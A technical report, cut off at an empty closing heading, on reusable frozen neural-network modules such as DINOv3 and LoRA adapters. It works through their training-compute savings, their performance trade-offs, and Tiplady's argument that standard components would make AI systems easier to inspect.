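# Reusable trained subnetworks in AI: retraining cost, performance and inspectability

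## What is a reusable trained subnetwork, and what is it meant to achieve?

A reusable trained subnetwork is a part of a neural network, with defined inputs and outputs, that developers train once and then build into several different systems. The common word for such a part is "module". *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) finds no definition of modularity that every field accepts, only the shared idea of a whole that divides into identifiable parts. That idea is too broad for discussing reuse, so in this report "module" means only a reusable trained subnetwork.

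Suppose one AI system sorts chest X-rays by what they show, and another maps farmland habitats from overhead images. Both have to detect edges, textures and shapes in raw pixels before they can identify anything about lungs or fields. Their developers can train a separate visual part for each system, or train one and use it in both.

Both systems are real, and both reuse a visual part that somebody else had trained. It came from DINOv3, a family of vision models whose largest member has about 7 billion adjustable numbers. In one experiment in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), the researchers kept that largest model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, with about 2.1 million adjustable numbers, or 0.03 per cent of the total. The farmland mapper, *DWFF-Net* (2025), contains a smaller DINOv3 model, also kept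 fixed. The two systems use different networks, but neither required its developers to train a visual part from scratch.

### Weights, gradients and training

The adjustable numbers in a network are its weights, and they are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results, called the layer's activations, become the input to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one score for each possible label.

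*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) compares each weight to a knob. An engineer chooses the arrangement of the layers, the training data and a loss, which is a single number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. A program, the optimiser, then turns the knobs. For each weight *w* it needs the gradient ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L changes when *w* changes slightly, and it moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

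w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 0.5. For an input of 2, it outputs 1, but the correct output is 3. With squared error as the loss, L is 4 and the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. A learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight to 0.9, the output to 1.8 and the loss to 1.44. Training repeats this step many times, updating all the weights at once. Each update uses the gradient from a small batch of examples, as Sun and Guyon describe, and one pass through all the batches is an epoch.

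In end-to-end training, every part of a system learns together from one final loss. This is possible because calculus gives a gradient of that loss for every weight in every layer. The parts adjust to one another, which tends to help performance. But no step in the procedure marks off a region that handles only vision, for example, so there may be no obvious piece to extract and reuse.

Adapting a trained network to a new purpose normally means more training. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* describes a possible exception, in which a large language model reads a network's weights and writes new ones from a description in words, without using gradients. In one case it recounts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a failing controller for a simulated car in a single reply, changing 3.5 per cent of its weights. If this method worked on large networks, avoiding retraining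 would be a weaker reason for reusing subnetworks. So far it has been demonstrated on controllers and game-playing networks, not on anything like a vision model with billions of weights.

### Frozen modules, heads and adapters

Developers freeze a module by keeping its weights fixed while they train other parts of the system. The frozen module still processes inputs. The head is the task-specific layers that developers train on top of a shared module. In the X-ray system, the frozen model turns each image into 4,096 numbers, and the head reduces these to 512 and then to scores for the labels. Nearly all of the head's 2.1 million weights are in the first reduction (4,096 × 512). One system can have several heads. *Foreseeing the Invisible* (2026), which reconstructs the missing parts of fossil leaves, put four on one shared trunk. Each head draws a different mask over the image, and the researchers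 could add or remove one without changing the rest of the system.

DINOv3 is a base model, a large network that its developers train once on broad data and that others then adapt to many uses. *DinoDental* (2026) compared three ways of adapting it to dental images, using the same task-specific layers each time. The first kept DINOv3 frozen. The second fine-tuned it, continuing its training on the new task with all its weights free to change. The third left its original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added ones.

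Small sets of trainable weights of that last sort are called adapters. The dental study used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which applies to individual weight matrices, the tables that hold a layer's weights. If a layer normally multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + λBA, where λ is a scaling constant, B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Training changes only B and A. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has about 1.05 million entries, while a rank-8 LoRA for it has 2 × 8 × 1,024 = 16,384 trainable weights, or 1.6 per cent as many.

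The interface is the form in which one module passes information to another. It can be text, or a vector of activations such as the 4,096 numbers above. It can also include activations from a module's inner layers. *SegDINO* (2025), a system that outlines objects in medical and everyday images, feeds its small trained decoder with activations from several inner layers of a frozen DINOv3, so the decoder depends on how those layers work as well as on the final output. This kind of interface makes the module harder to swap for another. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) says a reusable module should be portable across tasks, isolated, composable and stable. The last three mean, roughly, that the module has no unintended effects on its neighbours, combines with other modules, and keeps behaving as it did.

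The mixture of experts, a common design, is modular in structure but not reusable in this sense. It is a network with several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Developers normally train the experts and the router together as one model, and the training does not aim to make an expert usable in a different system.

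### Four questions about any modular design

Researchers developed these designs separately in translation, vision, robotics and other fields. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti, 2023) sorts them by four questions, and a design can combine almost any answer to one question with any answer to the others.

1. What does a module compute? It may alter the weights of an existing layer, as LoRA does. It may add something to the layer's input, as in prefix tuning, which places trained vectors ahead of the ones that come from the text. Or it may be a further function that takes the layer's output, as an adapter layer does. For a layer f with weights θ, an input x and a module with weights φ, these are f_{θ+φ}(x), f_θ([φ, x]) and f_φ(f_θ(x)). The differences are smaller than they look, since in each case the result comes down to the layer's original output (scaled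 down a little, for prefix tuning) plus a term that depends on the module. With LoRA this is plain arithmetic: (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx, leaving out the constant.

2. How does the system select modules? Someone who knows the task can fix the choice in advance. To generate dialogue in Swahili, a developer picks a module for dialogue and a module for Swahili. Where nobody knows the right division, a router has to learn it, as in a mixture of experts, and that brings troubles of its own, among them unstable training and a tendency to leave some modules idle. In a study on synthetic data by Mittal and colleagues, which the survey cites, learned selection made less use of the modules than a fixed choice did, and the modules specialised less.

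3. How does the system combine their outputs? It can average them, with weights, or run one into the next. MAD-X, a method for carrying skills from one language to another, passes the output of a language adapter into a task adapter. There is no annotated data for teaching a network to parse sentences in Guaraní, a South American language, but developers can train a Guaraní module and a parsing module separately and then chain them.

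4. How do the modules train? They can train jointly from the start, as experts do. Developers can also add them one at a time as new tasks arrive, usually with the earlier ones frozen, or fit them afterwards to a finished network. Ruder's online summary of *Modular Deep Learning* gives Flamingo as a case of the latter: its developers took a vision model and a language model that already existed, froze both, and trained new adapter layers that let the image influence the text.

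The X-ray classifier is about as simple as a modular design gets on these questions. A head takes the output of a frozen network, every image follows the same path, there are no outputs to average, and the head is trained after the rest of the network. Pfeiffer and colleagues found in 2023 that adding modules to a frozen network after its training was already the most common arrangement among leading models.

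### Tiplady's proposal

Paul Tiplady wanted to take reuse much further. He set out his idea in the discussion of "AI Safety Endgame Stories", an essay by Ivan Vendrov from 28 September 2022. Vendrov had asked how a small group could change the course of AI development, and one of his answers relied on technological attractor states. Once a technique leads its field, engineers adopt and improve it, which widens its lead, and alternatives fall behind even if they started out nearly as good. A modest push at the right time might therefore decide which technique everyone uses.

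Tiplady's candidate for such a state was a stock of "off-the-shelf" components for AI systems that would divide the work much as regions of the brain do. One would do the work of the visual cortex, others would handle movement or working memory, and a component for reasoning about three-dimensional space could build on the visual one. Manufacturers would make them as custom chips that each do one job cheaply. His central guess was that as models grow, the benefit of training a whole system end to end will at some point no longer justify the cost of relearning sight and movement. A developer who still wanted to avoid the standard parts would have to use several orders of magnitude more computation than the previous leader, or build a chip factory. Most would buy the parts, which would then attract research money and improve, giving developers even less reason to train their own.

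Reusable parts help safety because they stay the same. A model is hard to test thoroughly if its developer may retrain all of it every few months. If a visual component changes slowly and thousands of systems share it, researchers have time to find out what it represents, and the effort is worthwhile. The rest of the system is a network on top that connects the components and pursues the system's goals. Tiplady hoped that this network could stay thin, and he used parameter counts to argue when it would be too small to have relearned vision undetected, but he called this step the "shakiest" in the plan. He also suggested trying the idea with software modules before anyone makes a chip.

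He took care to separate this from what AI companies already did with base models. In ordinary fine-tuning, he thought, every weight may change, so a hundred products built on one base model can contain a hundred different visual parts, and a finding about one may not hold for the next. A frozen component has the same weights everywhere. (He put this as a question, and the contrast is less sharp than it may have seemed, given how often developers now freeze the base model and train only a head or an adapter.)

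Another participant in the discussion objected that giving up retraining and burning circuits into silicon would be uncompetitive, because a system that can keep learning has the advantage. Tiplady replied that he was speculating about a later time, when such components are so expensive to train that sharing them is worthwhile. The participant also argued that a system's safety depends on whatever steers its planning, which nobody will discover by studying the parts that process vision. Tiplady replied that the strategies at the top become easier to interpret once researchers know which objects in the world the lower components represent. That seems right, but researchers would still have to inspect the top network itself.

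### Three claims that can fail separately

The proposal combines three separate claims, about cost, performance and inspection. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Reusing a trained subnetwork is meant to save computation. *DWFF-Net* freezes DINOv3 partly for this reason, citing fewer weights to train, lower memory use and faster convergence. But reuse might not save computation overall when the shared module is much larger than a task requires, because every system that contains the module has to run it on every input. A small network trained for the task might use less computation over its lifetime. Developers would then have little reason to adopt the shared module, even if it performed well and was easy to study.

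Next, the loss of performance has to be acceptable. The best example is *DINOv3* (2025), in which the model's developers kept its 7 billion weights frozen and added comparatively little on top. They reported results that matched or beat the best existing systems in tasks as different as detecting objects and estimating depth. In the fossil study, a frozen model from the same family did not perform well enough. It completed each damaged leaf, but only with a generic rounded outline. When the researchers let all of its weights change, at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the layers on top, the system recovered the particular margin of each specimen within a few epochs. People who study fossil leaves need that margin, so the computation saved by freezing the model does not make up for losing it. One difference between the cases is that DINOv3's developers chose common tasks for comparing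 vision models, while the leaf study needed a kind of detail that broad training had apparently not made available in the frozen features.

The claim about inspection is that fixed parts are easier to understand and check. Freezing a module guarantees that a finding about its weights stays true, but it doesn't make the finding easier to reach, because a frozen network of 7 billion weights is as opaque as it was on the last day of its training. Sharing also adds a risk, since an unnoticed error goes into every system that contains the module, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that poorly aligned components may spread or amplify existing biases. Reused modules could therefore save money, perform well and become universal without anyone understanding them. Tiplady's plan needs all three claims to hold, because developers will adopt standard components for their cost and performance, but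 the gain in safety depends on what researchers can learn from them.

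## How much compute does training a module once and reusing it save?

Training a dense network, which uses all its weights on every token, takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and a FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Freezing a module lowers the factor of 6 by an amount that depends on where the module sits in the system.

### Where the 6 comes from

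Consider one layer with weights W, input x and output y = Wx. On the way forward, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so N weights use 2ND FLOP over D tokens. The backward pass then works from the loss towards the input, and at each layer it computes two gradients:

- ∂L/∂x = Wᵀ(∂L/∂y), the gradient for the layer's input, from which the calculation for the layer below starts;
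- ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y)xᵀ, the gradient for the weights.

Each takes another multiplication and addition per weight, or 2ND FLOP over the whole of training, which brings the total to 6ND. (D counts repeats, so two epochs on the same text double it.)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports the same two-to-one ratio between the backward and forward passes in *backward forward FLOP ratio*. The exception is the first layer, where the ratio is one to one because nothing below that layer needs a gradient. Updating the weights takes another 2 FLOP per weight with plain gradient descent and about 18 with Adam, a popular optimiser. This happens once per batch, so it adds little compute when batches are large.

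The rule is rough, partly because it leaves out attention (comparing tokens with one another), which can take significant compute for long texts. It also fails for convolutional networks, which apply each weight at many positions in an image and so use far more than 2 FLOP per weight on each forward pass. Their compute still splits into three roughly equal parts, though, and the savings from freezing depend on that split.

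Training doesn't require gradients for a frozen module's weights, so the module's compute falls to at most 4ND. If the module is at the input end, with no trainable layers below it, the backward pass can stop before reaching it, and its compute falls to 2ND. If there are trainable layers below or inside the module, gradients still have to pass through it and its compute stays at 4ND, as with Flamingo's frozen language model, which has new layers inside it.

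LoRA is one of the 4ND cases because its small matrices are spread throughout the network. For an N by N weight matrix and a LoRA of rank R, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* counts 2N² + 6NR multiply-and-add steps per token, against 3N² for full fine-tuning. The rank-8 LoRA from the earlier example therefore needs 68 per cent of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, although it trains only 1.6 per cent as many weights.

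Storing the outputs of a frozen module at the input end of a network can save even more compute. The module's weights never change, so the same input always gives the same output, and a second epoch can read the result from disk. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) ran each image through a frozen network once and then trained or refitted only the head. Images with one vector each need little storage. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so a million images need about 8 gigabytes. Text may need a vector for every token, and ten billion tokens would take about 82 terabytes. Storing outputs also rules out the common practice of randomly cropping or recolouring images at each epoch, since every altered image needs a new pass through the module.

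### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a module of 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Each task then adds a head of 0.1 billion weights and uses 10 billion tokens of its own data. Assume for now that training a system from scratch requires all 1.1 billion weights and all 110 billion tokens. The totals below include training the shared module.

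| Arrangement | Added by each task (FLOP) | Total, two tasks | Total, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every system from scratch | 7.26 × 10²⁰ | 1.45 × 10²¹ | 7.26 × 10²¹ |
| Shared module, fine-tuned for each task | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.26 × 10²¹ |
| Shared module, frozen, with the new layers below it | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 1.06 × 10²¹ |
| Shared module, frozen at the input end | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 8.6 × 10²⁰ |
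| The same, with its outputs already in storage | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

With ten tasks, fine-tuning a shared module takes 83 per cent less compute than training everything from scratch. Freezing the module at the input end saves only a further 5.5 per cent of the from-scratch compute.

Companies that fine-tune a shared base model therefore already get the larger saving. In this example, Tiplady's frozen components would further cut the total compute for ten tasks by about a third, from 1.26 × 10²¹ to 8.6 × 10²⁰.

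The incentive to freeze a module looks stronger for a developer who adopts one that somebody else has trained. That developer uses 6.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with fine-tuning and 2.6 × 10¹⁹ with a frozen module, a cut of 61 per cent. So freezing can be attractive to each adopter even though it changes total compute only modestly.

### How many tasks it takes to break even

Write C for the cost of training the module, S for the cost of training one system from scratch and c for the cost of adding one task to the module. For k tasks, sharing costs C + kc and separate training costs kS, so sharing is cheaper when

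k > C / (S − c)

provided that S is larger than c. If it isn't, sharing never pays. The cost of adding a task is c = (aM + 6H)T, where M is the number of weights in the module, H the number in the head and T the number of tokens for the task. The multiplier a is 6 for a fine-tuned module, 4 for a frozen one above trainable layers, 2 for a frozen one at the input end and close to 0 with stored outputs.

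In the worked example, a frozen input-end module breaks even at 0.86 tasks, so sharing the module saves compute from the first task. That result is suspiciously good, and it follows from assuming that a system trained from scratch needs all 110 billion tokens. Other assumptions give very different results.

| What changes from the worked example | First number of tasks at which a frozen module is cheaper | The same, with fine-tuning |
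|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The module needs 1 trillion tokens | 9 | 10 |
| A system from scratch needs only 20 billion tokens | 6 | 10 |
| A system from scratch needs 0.3 billion weights and 30 billion tokens | 22 | never |
| A system from scratch needs 0.1 billion weights and 10 billion tokens | never | never |

The case for sharing depends mostly on how much compute a specialised system would need, which varies by task. A system that has to handle almost any photograph or document probably resembles the first rows, while one that checks a single product on a factory line may resemble the last. Freezing usually adds little to the saving, but in the fourth row it determines whether sharing saves any compute.

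Even in that fourth row, training is only part of the compute. The shared system has 1.1 billion weights and the specialised one 0.3 billion, so the shared one uses an extra 1.6 billion FLOP for every token it processes after deployment. Once the module has been trained, reusing it saves 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training per task, but the extra compute per token cancels that saving after 17.5 billion tokens, which a busy product could reach quickly.

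### Early measurements

The sums above assume that a reused part shortens the training for a new task. Researchers at Google DeepMind began to measure this in 2016, with networks that learned to play video games. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained a network, which they called a column, on one game. They then froze it and added a second column with random weights for another game. Each layer i of the new column took input from the layer below it and also from the matching layer of the frozen column:

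h_i⁽²⁾ = f(W_i h_{i−1}⁽²⁾ + U_i h_{i−1}⁽¹⁾)

Here h is a layer's activations, with the column number as a superscript, and f is the nonlinear function. Training changed only the weights inside the new column (W) and on the sideways links (U), so the network kept its skill at the first game. In practice, the researchers put small trainable networks on these links.

Each method's score is the average points it collected over the whole of training, as a percentage of the average for a single column trained only on the new game. The table gives means, with medians in brackets.

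| Method for the second game | Variants of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the output layer | 35 (7) | 41 (21) | 88 (85) |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| New column beside a frozen random column | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| New column beside a frozen trained column | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |

The frozen column helped about as much as fine-tuning, and somewhat more on the variants of Pong. A few very large gains raised the mean for the mazes to 491, while the median was only 115. The random column, a control, contained no knowledge of any game, yet it raised scores on Pong and the mazes, so some of the apparent benefit of reuse there came from having a larger network. The figures are averages of the best 3 out of 25 runs, so they show what each method can do with settings that suit it.

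These scores are measured per game step, though, and each step takes more compute with two columns. A frozen column of the same size adds 2N FLOP per step to the new column's 6N, an increase of a third before counting the sideways links. A 32 per cent gain in points per step on Atari might therefore be no gain per FLOP. The problem gets worse with more tasks, because each new column links to all the earlier ones, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of columns. However, Rusu and colleagues found that later columns used a shrinking share of this capacity, and suggested pruning the unused part.

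In *PathNet*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017) used a network with three or four layers of 10 to 20 small modules each. Each path through the network ran only a few modules per layer. An evolutionary search tried different paths, trained them briefly and copied the better ones with small changes. After the first task, the researchers froze the best path, reset all the other weights and searched again for the second task, with the frozen modules available for reuse.

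PathNet took an average of 167 rounds of search to learn two tasks that involved telling apart pairs of noisy handwritten digits, compared with 195 for separate networks trained from scratch and 229 for fine-tuning. On Atari games, the average speed-up was 1.33 for PathNet and 1.16 for fine-tuning. Much of this came from one pair of games, River Raid followed by Robotank, without which the averages fall to about 1.17 and 1.05. Reuse sometimes hurt performance. In Star Gunner, every PathNet run that started from another game scored at most half as well as a fresh network. PathNet was also tuned more extensively, as its Atari results are the best from 243 combinations of settings, compared with 45 for its competitors.

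The basic design of frozen columns is still in use. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) applies it to robot skills and replaces each full matrix on the sideways links with two thin ones, as LoRA does. Each link also has a trainable gate that can nearly shut it off, because signals from unrelated skills can make the robot worse at a new task than if it had learned that task alone.

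### Time and memory on real hardware

The FLOP count predicts actual training time fairly well for a frozen module at the input end. By that count, training can be at most about three times faster than full fine-tuning (2ND against 6ND), before adding the head's compute. In more recent measurements, *ViT-Split* (2025), a method that adds task heads to a frozen vision model, trained 1.4 to 3 times faster than full fine-tuning.

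The position of the frozen part matters about as much as the derivation implies. In *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, Ko (2025) adapted Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, by training selected columns of its weight matrices. Doing this in all 32 layers took 6 hours and 4 minutes. Completely freezing the bottom quarter of the layers cut the time by 13 per cent, and freezing the bottom half cut it by 29 per cent, compared with the 12.5 and 25 per cent given by the count. Freezing a quarter of the layers barely changed accuracy on a broad test of knowledge (52.04 against 52.02), but freezing half lowered the score to 47.10, only slightly above the unadapted model's 45.9.

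The time LoRA saves rarely matches the expected figure of about a third. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025) reports a saving of around 10 per cent for networks that recognise human activities (2,505 seconds against 2,772 on one dataset). *LoRA-Diffusion* (2026) reports that standard LoRA took longer than full fine-tuning on a model of 138 million weights, 20.7 minutes against 18.3. Ko also found LoRA slower on GPT-2 XL, a language model of 1.5 billion weights, where one forward and backward pass took 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 without. He attributes this to the graphics processor (GPU) running LoRA's small matrices as separate steps, one after another, which on a model of modest size adds more time than the reduced arithmetic saves.

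Other studies found much larger savings than the FLOP count can explain. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) reports that LoRA reduced training time by 68.6 per cent. In *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025), training took 59 to 73 minutes with smaller LoRAs, compared with 384 minutes for full training. That study's GPU had only 8 gigabytes of memory, and larger LoRAs lost most of the time advantage once they strained it. When memory is that limited, it probably affects training time more than the amount of arithmetic does.

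Freezing weights saves memory most reliably. Full fine-tuning has to store each weight, its gradient and the optimiser's records of past gradients. *LoRAFusion* (2025) gives the total as 16nk bytes for an n by k matrix, or 2nk + 32r(n + k) if the matrix is frozen and a LoRA of rank r is trained instead. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 16, this reduces memory from 268 megabytes to 38. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026), training only a final layer on a frozen vision model needed about 15 per cent of the memory of full fine-tuning, little enough for an older GPU.

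Part of this gap comes from the choice of optimiser. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, which make up half of the 16 bytes, while plain gradient descent keeps none. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) reports that plain gradient descent clearly beat Adam at the standard settings when fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 1 to 16 examples per class. Where that holds, full fine-tuning needs less memory than the usual comparison suggests.

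### Costs and savings outside the sum

Training also has to store activations for the backward pass. A frozen module at the input end can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. With LoRA, most activations must be kept or recalculated during the backward pass. Recalculating them should add one forward pass, or 2ND on top of LoRA's 4ND, so 50% more computation is a better estimate than the doubling given in the malware study.

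Finding a good module also takes compute. In the worked example, trying five candidate modules with a frozen-module run for each takes 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about as much as fine-tuning one module for two tasks. Training settings need their own search, because those that suit full fine-tuning may not suit an adapter. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, which shortens the search. The number of epochs can also matter more than the compute each step takes. In *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction* (2026), prefix tuning used less memory than LoRA (10.7 gigabytes against 14.2) but took almost two and a half times as long, because it needed three epochs and LoRA needed one. If the module's developers later replace it, users may have to retrain the heads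 they trained on it.

Freezing a module can also save compute when the systems run, which may matter more than any saving in training. If several heads need to process the same input, the frozen module can run once for all of them. For four tasks in the worked example, separate systems use 8.8 billion FLOP per token, while one module with four heads uses 2.8 billion. *Visual Perception Engine* (2025), software for robots that have to judge several things from the same camera image, measured a speed-up of up to 2.3 times when one frozen DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) replaced a separate copy for each task. Fine-tuned copies can't share a pass in this way because their weights differ. With LoRA, one server can hold a single base model with many adapters and process requests for them together, but two adapters usually need two passes over the same input because they change the activations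 inside the model.

The saving also disappears when only one head is in use at a time. *Sparse by Command* (2026) describes a driving system with one shared visual part and a separate head for each navigation command. Sharing reduces the number of weights, but the whole visual part runs on every camera frame and computes features the current command doesn't need. The paper proposes skipping those features, which is practical because the command is known in advance and usually stays the same for hundreds of frames.

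## How much performance is lost when a reused module is frozen?

A frozen module can lower performance for two reasons. Its features (the input properties its activations represent) may be too specific to its original task. The new layers above it may also fail to work well with it, because layers that train together adapt to one another in ways that new layers can't easily reproduce. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) found a way to tell these two causes apart.

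### Two causes of loss

The researchers used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They split the classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, added new layers with random weights on top, and trained the new layers on B. They repeated this for every number of copied layers from one to seven.

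A drop in accuracy could then come from either cause, so they added a control. They copied the first layers of the B network, froze them and trained new upper layers on B again. The frozen features suit the task because they come from a network already trained on it, so any loss in the control must come from the broken fit between layers.

The control lost no accuracy when the cut came after layer 1 or 2. Cuts in the middle of the network, especially after layers 4 and 5, lowered accuracy below the original 62.5 per cent, but it was nearly back to that level when the cut came after layer 6. This is strange because the original network's upper layers had weights that gave full accuracy, yet retraining didn't produce them again.

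When the frozen layers came from the A network, the first two again transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dipped slightly at layer 3 and fell further from layer 4 onwards. Yosinski and colleagues compared this with the control and concluded that the broken fit caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while features too specific to A caused most of the loss at layers 6 and 7.

The total loss depended heavily on how similar the tasks were. With a random split, which puts some cats and some dogs in each half, the loss was 8 percentage points when seven layers were frozen. With a split between 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural ones, the loss reached 25 points.

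Fine-tuning the copied layers removed both kinds of loss. It also beat training on the target classes alone, by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 when at least five layers came from the other network. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because fine-tuned controls that trained for just as long didn't improve. In these experiments, freezing the layers therefore also meant missing this gain.

Each network took nine and a half days to train, so there were only a few runs per layer, and these exact losses probably don't carry over to current models. Developers can still use the control, though. If a frozen module performs poorly on a new task, they can train a new head for the module's original task. If that also performs poorly, the problem may be a poor fit between the frozen module and the new head rather than the module's features.

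### When freezing helps

Freezing can also improve performance when inputs differ from the training data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) adapted vision networks pretrained on large image collections, either by training only a new final layer and freezing the rest or by fine-tuning all the weights. They then tested the networks on images similar to the adaptation data and on images that differed from it. In one test, networks trained on satellite images of North America had to classify images of Africa and Europe. In another, networks trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings.

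| Method | Accuracy on familiar images (%) | Accuracy on shifted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Train only the head | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train the head first, then fine-tune everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuned networks scored about 2 points higher than frozen ones on familiar images and 7 points lower on shifted ones. The gap was widest in the test with sketches, where fine-tuned networks scored 55.5 per cent on the shifted images and frozen ones scored 79.7 per cent.

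An example with two inputs shows why this happens. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained module computes x₁ + x₂, and the head multiplies the result by a number v. In every training example, x₂ is 0. Training only the head gives v = 2, which is correct for every input.

If we instead fine-tune everything, with the head v starting at 0, the module's weight on x₂ stays at 1, because its gradient has x₂ as a factor and x₂ is always 0 in the training data. The head and the weight on x₁ change until their product is 2, which happens at about 1.25 and 1.60 respectively if the steps are very small. The training loss is then zero, but when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the system outputs 1.25 instead of the correct answer, 2.

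Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks and called it feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data, and the head adjusts to the changed features. Other inputs keep roughly their old features, which the head no longer fits. In real networks, the features of familiar images moved more than those of shifted images, as predicted, but the difference was small. On a dataset of animals, the average distances were 0.0188 and 0.0167. Stopping the training early didn't solve the problem. Even when the researchers chose the stopping point using the shifted test images, fine-tuning reached 61.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.1 per cent for the frozen networks.

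Their remedy, shown in the last row of the table, was to train the head on the frozen module first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, if v is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, the loss is zero and no weight moves. On the animal dataset, this method moved the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did and took about the same compute. It still changes the module's weights, so it doesn't suit standard components like the ones Tiplady proposed.

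Freezing is more accurate than fine-tuning on shifted images only if the features are good and the shift is large. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the animal test with an older pretrained network, which was 10 per cent less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning scored 71 per cent on the shifted images and freezing scored 66. Fine-tuning also scored higher, by 92.3 per cent to 82.7, on a set of images whose makers had tried to match the training data closely. Kumar and colleagues expected the case for preserving features to get stronger as pretrained networks improved.

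### One frozen visual module for many tasks

*DINOv3* is the best evidence that they were right. Meta's researchers froze its largest version and compared it with specialised systems whose developers had fine-tuned the visual part.

| Task and test | Frozen DINOv3 | Best fine-tuned competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects, COCO (precision) | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Finding objects in altered conditions, COCO-O (precision) | 66.4 | 64.0 |
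| Labelling every pixel, ADE20k (overlap with the correct regions) | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Estimating depth, NYUv2 (error, lower is better) | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Estimating depth, ETH3D (error) | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Estimating depth, DIODE (error) | 25.6 | 18.2 |

Most of these differences are small, but all the results in the middle column came from a single set of weights. DINOv3's lead in object detection is larger on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of objects under six types of changed conditions. Fine-tuning would produce this pattern if it distorted the competitors' features, but DINOv3's larger size might also produce it.

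The table doesn't measure how much performance is lost by freezing, since that would require fine-tuning the same DINOv3 model on the same tasks. The main reason for caution is DINOv3's size, which may have made up for any loss. One competitor in object detection scored 65.9 on COCO with a visual part of 300 million weights, and DINOv3 has about 22 times as many. The larger model also needs more computation at run time, about 14.5 trillion FLOP for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, compared with 0.7 trillion for the 300-million-weight version of DINOv3.

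Some of the heads were large. The one for object detection had 100 million weights. The one for labelling pixels had 927 million, and the researchers trained it on two other datasets before ADE20k. With a single linear layer on top, and at a lower image resolution, the frozen model scored 55.9 on ADE20k, which is impressive for such a simple head but 7 points short of the best result. Tiplady hoped that the network connecting his components could stay thin, but these figures suggest that keeping it thin lowers performance.

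DINOv3 learned from still images and is weaker on tasks that depend on movement. In a test of telling short videos apart by their motion, it reached 70.8 per cent accuracy, while V-JEPA 2, a model designed for video, reached 75.4. Both were frozen, so the difference comes from what each had learned beforehand (and perhaps from DINOv3 processing each frame separately). The researchers also put a smaller DINOv3 into VGGT, a system that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. This version of VGGT outperformed the earlier one in all three tasks they tried, but they fine-tuned DINOv3, so the result isn't evidence for freezing.

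*RootQuantV2* (2026) tests the effect of freezing more directly. It estimates the length and surface area of plant roots from underground photographs, using a frozen, medium-sized DINOv3 with small trained adapters. Unfreezing the top layers brought no improvement, whereas in the fossil study, unfreezing a model from the same family recovered the leaf margins. Roots in soil and fossil leaves are both very different from everyday photographs, so unfamiliar subject matter can't be the whole explanation. The type of output may matter more, since the root system has to produce two numbers per image, while the leaf system has to redraw a fine edge.

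### Does a separate visual module help at all?

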